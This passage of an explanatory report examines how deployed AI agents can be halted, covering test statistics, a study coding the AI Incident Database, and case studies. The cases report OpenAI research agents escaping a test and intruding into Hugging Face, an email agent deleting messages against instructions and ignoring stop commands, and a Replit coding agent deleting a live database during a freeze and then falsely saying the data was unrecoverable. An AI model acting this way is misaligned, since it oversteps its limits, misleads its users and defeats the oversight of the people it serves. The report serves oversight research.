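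Until such checks are common, buyers have to rely largely on what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, released in February 2026, documents 30 widely used, highly autonomous products. It covers legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. In five of the products, users could not easily intervene once a task had begun.

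The other 25 cannot necessarily be fully halted. A user may be able to interrupt the work she sees while a scheduled job or sub-agent continues. The Index also mostly covers the most widely deployed products, so an agent from a small company may not be in it.

A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for the record of a timed halt. Eurasia Review recommends that each result come with the system's configuration, its workload and the conditions under which it failed. If the vendor halted one agent that was answering questions, the result is of little use to a bank that plans to run twelve agents making payments.

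### How much 30 successful halts prove

Suppose the bank halts its agent 30 times and every halt works. If each halt has the same probability *p* of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance that all 30 succeed is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%.

The bank can therefore rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, a failure rate above 9.5%. It cannot rule out a rate of 5%.

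| Halts | Failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

When no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The bank in an earlier example halted its agent about 21 times in 1,000 days. At a failure rate of 9.5%, about two of those halts would not work.

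A short series of trials can also miss misbehaviour that is not especially rare. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation. If the runs were independent, a tester who stopped after 30 runs would have had about an 8% chance of seeing no such action.

The bank also has to define failure before it starts testing. Suppose its limit is 30 seconds from the order to the agent's last action. If 29 halts take 10 seconds each and one takes 400, one halt in 30 has failed and the upper bound on the failure rate is 14.9%, even though the average of 23 seconds is within the limit. Eurasia Review also notes that averages can hide occasional dangerous delays.

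These figures are too optimistic if the trials resemble each other. Suppose the bank's 300 halts cover 10 situations, with 30 halts in each. If success depends entirely on the situation, for instance on whether a sub-agent is running, the repeats add no information, so the bank has only 10 useful trials and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%.

Most cases lie between these extremes. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely repeats resemble each other, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. If *n* is the number of halts and *m* the number of repeats per situation, the effective number of trials is roughly *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

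| Correlation between repeats | Effective trials out of 300 | 95% upper limit, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

If every halt has succeeded, the bank cannot estimate the correlation because its results are all the same. It can reduce the problem by testing more situations. With 100 situations repeated three times each, a correlation of 0.5 still leaves 150 effective trials and an upper limit of 2%. Some repetition is worthwhile because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions.

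The bank also has to repeat the tests when the agent changes. Eurasia Review would require a new assessment after a new model, an added tool, wider permissions or a change in how the system delegates work. For example, 300 successful halts of the old agent prove little about whether the bank can stop a new version that can start sub-agents.

### Signs of a flattering test

Testers can follow the procedure honestly and still make an agent look easier to stop than it is. A buyer or inspector who reads a test report should look for these signs:

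- Staff knew the date. The best people were probably on duty and watching the screen, so the test hardly measured detection or decision. Advance notice is sensible for a first rehearsal, but the bank should not count that time as its stopping time.
- The system was idle. There were no half-finished transfers to leave in a mess, and no queue that could keep moving after the halt.
- Only one agent was running. Nothing could restart it, take over its task or interfere with its shutdown.
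- A dashboard was the only witness. Tsipursky considers a green indicator insufficient evidence, since it may show only that the visible part of the agent has stopped.
- Part of the halt took place on paper. SANS asks organisations when they last replaced every credential for real. A plan that allows ten minutes for this may take a day if nobody knows which systems use the old ones.
- The report leaves out failed attempts. If testers fixed a fault after the fifth halt and counted only the 30 that followed, readers should know about the first five.

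### When people need the service

A live drill stops a service that people may need. At the volumes assumed earlier, halting the bank's agent for ten minutes would delay about 50 transfers and interrupt about 200 conversations. Running all 300 trials this way would take the agent out of service for 50 hours, or five ten-hour working days.

A bank can run most trials on a copy of the system, with simulated accounts and a realistic workload. A few live halts each year show whether the copy behaves like the real system and whether staff respond in time. If a live halt takes 19 minutes and the same halt on the copy takes 10 seconds, the bank should stop relying on the copy's results until it can explain the difference.

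The bank can also make the live halts less disruptive, for example by halting only one of its twelve agents or only transfers to new recipients. It should hold queued payments instead of cancelling them, have extra clerks ready, and let the observer end the drill if an urgent payment gets stuck. When the agent has to stop for maintenance anyway, staff can stop it with the emergency control without disrupting customers any further. But maintenance usually happens at quiet times, so the bank still needs to test a halt on a busy Friday.

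Matthew Rogers, an industrial control systems expert at CISA, advises organisations to start small, for instance by testing whether employees can reach each other by backup methods during an outage. He also warns, in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, that "short, isolated little tests" can create a false impression until an organisation tests its whole system. Small drills are therefore a good way for the bank to prepare for the full drill it still needs.

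Some evidence suggests that regular testing is worth the disruption. Among organisations in the SANS survey that tested their resilience plans at least once a year and had made cybersecurity a full part of their recovery planning, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are the organisations' own estimates, and well-run organisations may both test more and recover faster for other reasons.

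Some systems should never be tested with a live drill. A hospital can instead test an infusion pump on a bench with water in it, and a car maker can test an emergency stop on a closed track. For the bank's agent, a short halt should be tolerable. If a halt would do serious harm because too few clerks could take over, the bank should fix that shortage before the next drill, since a real fault could stop the agent for a whole day.

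## What happened when deployed systems needed stopping

Few developers publish the results of halt tests, so most of the evidence about stopping AI systems comes from cases where a system has already done harm. Perez examined about 1,400 of these in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. His figures show how often anyone stopped a system, and three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show why stopping one can be hard.

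### How Perez counted

The May 2026 version of the database held 1,480 incidents, dating from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 independently. For each incident they read a summary and up to eight reports, and answered three questions:

1. Was the AI system central to the harm? Perez dropped 187 incidents in which it was incidental, which left 1,213.
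2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. If nothing did, could something have? A stop might have been available but unused, possible but absent, or not feasible even in principle.

When the models disagreed, Perez decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered in advance. The last rule resolved any remaining doubt against his own argument, so a doubtful stop counted as a stop.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. The other 241 ended in one of five ways:

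| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew it | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud company cut it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system worked in real time | 32 | 13% |

Kill switches like those in the American bills were the rarest way of stopping deployed systems. More often someone decided to stop the system, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of launch because of its racist posts.

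The line between a stop and no stop is less clear than the table suggests. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already over. He counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 as a stop, although the pedestrian its car had hit was already dead. In both cases, machines left running could have hit someone else.

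### What was missing

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Perez classed no stop as impossible, but this means little because he counted a stop as possible even if someone would first have had to invent the technology. In 2016, for example, the cameras on a Tesla using Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry trailer from a bright sky, and the car drove under the trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The hazard detection that could have stopped the car did not yet exist.

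Perez then sorted the 632 by what was missing. In 506, a stop was technically available, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to make someone use it. In the other 126, the technology was missing. His main example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts kept using it for bail and sentencing after journalists had documented racial disparities in its scores. Wisconsin's supreme court heard a challenge in 2016 and let judges keep using it, with some cautions.

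One could also argue that the Wisconsin court could have stopped the system's use and chose not to. The two models disagreed at this boundary on 273 of the 972 incidents.

The overall figures also hide a sharp difference between kinds of harm and kinds of system:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing technology |
|---|---|---|---|
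| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 8% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 10% |
| Harm through information | 236 | 50 | 17% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 80% |
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 | 13% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 42% |
| AI agents, including self-driving cars and robots | 5 | 30 | 86% |

The last row matters most to a bank that runs an AI agent, but it covers only 35 incidents. Of the 30 that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents.

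People stopped agents in 32% of the 120 incidents involving them, compared with 18% of incidents involving other systems. This is compatible with the lack of technology for stopping agents in time, because a company can withdraw a fleet of cars after a crash even if nothing could have prevented the first car from crashing. Perez does not know whether people are warier of autonomous machines or whether these machines are more dangerous.

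Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up the same political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a system protecting itself.

### How far the figures hold

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models had agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents. That sounds better than it is. Most incidents had no stop, so models that gave each answer as often as these did, but at random, would still have agreed about 63% of the time. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa gives the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the coders covered:

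κ = (0.80 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63) = 0.46

The models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible (kappa 0.32). Perez notes that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category. This is a reasonable defence of the first kappa but a weaker one of the 0.32, because the answers on feasibility were more evenly spread.

Two models from rival companies can also agree on a wrong result. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the result in five. He had picked difficult and serious cases, so this sample does not show the error rate for the whole database.

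The 80% figure describes the database fairly reliably. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically without help from Perez or his rules, the share with no stop was 83%. Resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the overall figure to about 86%.

Because the database collects things that went wrong, its share of cases with no stop is not the rate at which attempts to stop AI fail. Suppose 1,000 systems malfunction and people stop 800 of them before any harm. If the database records 5% of those 800 cases and 60% of the other 200, it will contain 40 stops and 120 cases with no stop. The share with no stop would then be 75% in the database, but 20% among all 1,000 malfunctions.

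**The claim that authority is usually what is missing** depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told both models to class harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content and a way to enforce it across borders. But he also noted in the instructions that reliably screening such content is not technically feasible, so a reader could just as well call many of these gaps technical.

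Perez tested the rule's effect on 78 incidents where he had used it to settle a disagreement. Reversing all 78 decisions would lower the legal share from 80% to no less than 68%. But the models had also applied the rule in their own coding. Claude's explanations cite it in 331 of the 506 legal gaps and Codex's in 322. Both cite it in 249, so at least one cites it in 404.

Without those 404 incidents, the majority reverses, with 126 technical gaps and 102 legal ones. These counts come from keyword searches, and many of the 404 might have been legal gaps under any sensible rule. Still, the study cannot establish that law is missing more often than technology across AI as a whole. The high share of legal gaps among incidents on which both models agreed does not help establish this, because both were following the same instruction.

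The finding about agents and physical harm is stronger. The rule favours classifying incidents as legal gaps, so it cannot have created a technical majority. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, and the models were less consistent about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it. But 13 of the 30 technical gaps among agents would have to be misclassified for legal gaps to outnumber technical ones.

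### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Perez's data end before July 2026, when OpenAI's research agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The agents were not a product in ordinary use, but both companies have described in unusual detail how the agents were stopped.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort security alerts, and several alerts taken together revealed the break-in. The agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. Staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

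They also had to reconstruct the agents' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial AI models they tried first refused to process the attack commands because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the team switched to an openly released model on its own servers. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, so slow weekend cover may have contributed.

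Hugging Face had authority only over its own systems. It could shut the agents out, but it did not know whose they were, so it could not ask anyone to switch them off. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July.

OpenAI could have switched the agents off, and it had received warnings for weeks. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
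|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the agents' shared software store crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | It took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
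| 17 July | It had learned of Hugging Face's disclosure | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity linked to the store | Staff investigated |
| 20 July | Evidence connected its agents to the intrusion | It stopped the test, blocked it from running again and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion at Hugging Face began and 23 days after the alert on 27 June. Some related systems ran for longer. OpenAI's teams reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using the same family of models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and on 29 July it shut down another version that staff had missed in the earlier shutdown. Nothing suggests that this version was misbehaving.

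The decision on 27 June looks poor in hindsight. Pausing a test disrupts a laboratory far less than halting payments disrupts a bank, so fairly weak evidence should have been enough. But the agents were taking a hacking test, and scanning a network may have looked like part of it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using the store as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of this in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

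An earlier pause might not have prevented the intrusion by itself. OpenAI intervened on 5 July and fixed the flaws it knew about before resuming, but by 9 July its agents had found another way onto the internet. The company would also have needed to test its repairs more strictly before restarting.

A Reuters investigation, carried in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, found that OpenAI had not noticed its agents' role until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not describe them. OpenAI later confirmed in its own report that it had made the connection only on 20 July. It disclosed its role the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according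 to The Record.

OpenAI argues that its products have protections these agents lacked. Its automatic review system flagged many of the dangerous actions when the company ran it on records from the incident. In another OpenAI test, ChatGPT's setup and instructions could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed these results. Better detection alone would not have been enough, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

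### An agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. For weeks it worked well on a test inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she connected it to her real inbox in February 2026 and asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but it began deleting them even though she had told it to wait for her approval. She saw at once what it was doing wrong and didn't need anyone's permission to stop it.

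Yue messaged the agent from her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*. She ran to the computer and ended the program. Because she had to reach the computer to stop the agent, it could have continued until she got home if she had been on a train.

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) writes in Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. The entry dates from June, so the case is not in Perez's figures.

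The likely cause was the size of the real inbox. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent's software compresses the earlier parts of a long session when it reaches that limit. Yue's instruction to wait was lost in that compression. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but was not sure whether she had missed one.

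Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The design is at least as much to blame, because her only safeguard was an instruction in the text that the software compressed. Weeks of success on the small inbox would not have exposed this weakness if that inbox never produced enough text to reach the model's limit. The agent could have read and sorted her email without permission to delete it, and losing the instruction would then have done little harm.

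3DTested reports that other users told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only the word "stop". If they were right, OpenClaw would have passed any longer message to the model as more text to interpret. A stop command that works only in one exact form is of little use to someone who needs to stop the deletion of her email and does not know that form.

### The deleted database at Replit

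In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin found out too late to stop the deletion.

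By Lemkin's account, the agent then wrote that he could not restore the data, but he recovered the records by returning the database to an earlier version. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recovering them.

As the project's owner, Lemkin had the right to impose a freeze, but the agent could still make changes during it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing code. Separating the databases is the more dependable measure because it protects the live data even when a user forgets to change modes.

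### Which promises failed

None of the people or organisations in these cases had the ability, promised in China's 2021 Norms, to stop the system "at any time", but they lacked it for different reasons.

| Case | Refusal | Override or other intervention | Exit or suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Failed: the court let judges use the score over a defendant's objection | Available: a judge could disregard the score | Failed: the court declined to end its use |
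| Hugging Face | Failed: the company never agreed to deal with the agents | Worked late: staff shut the agents out of its systems | Failed: only OpenAI could halt the agents, and it did so on 20 July |
| Yue's inbox | Not at issue: she chose the agent | Failed: the agent ignored her corrections | Failed from her phone, worked at the computer |
| Replit | Not at issue: Lemkin chose the agent | Worked afterwards: he restored the data | Failed: nothing enforced the freeze |

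Yue and Lemkin already had the authority to stop their agents, so more formal rights would not have helped them. They needed a control outside the agent. This fits Perez's finding that agents usually lack the technical means of stopping, although two cases chosen because they are well known cannot confirm it.

Hugging Face did not know whom to ask. Article 17 of the Norms requires suppliers to help with interventions, but this only helps someone who can identify the supplier. If agents had to carry a verifiable identifier when they used other companies' services, a victim could contact the operator within minutes. Agents that had broken out of their test environment might not have kept their identifiers, so the operator would still have to watch for escapes.

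OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face, but its staff decided that stopping them was unnecessary. A rule that the test pauses after any unexplained network scanning might have changed that decision, whereas a stop button would not have.

The OECD's clause is easier to satisfy than the Chinese one because it sets no time limit. OpenAI could argue that it met the OECD's standard on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. Perez's totals have a similar weakness, because he counts a halt after nine days the same as one after nine seconds. Some of his 241 stops, such as Uber's, came only after the system had harmed people.
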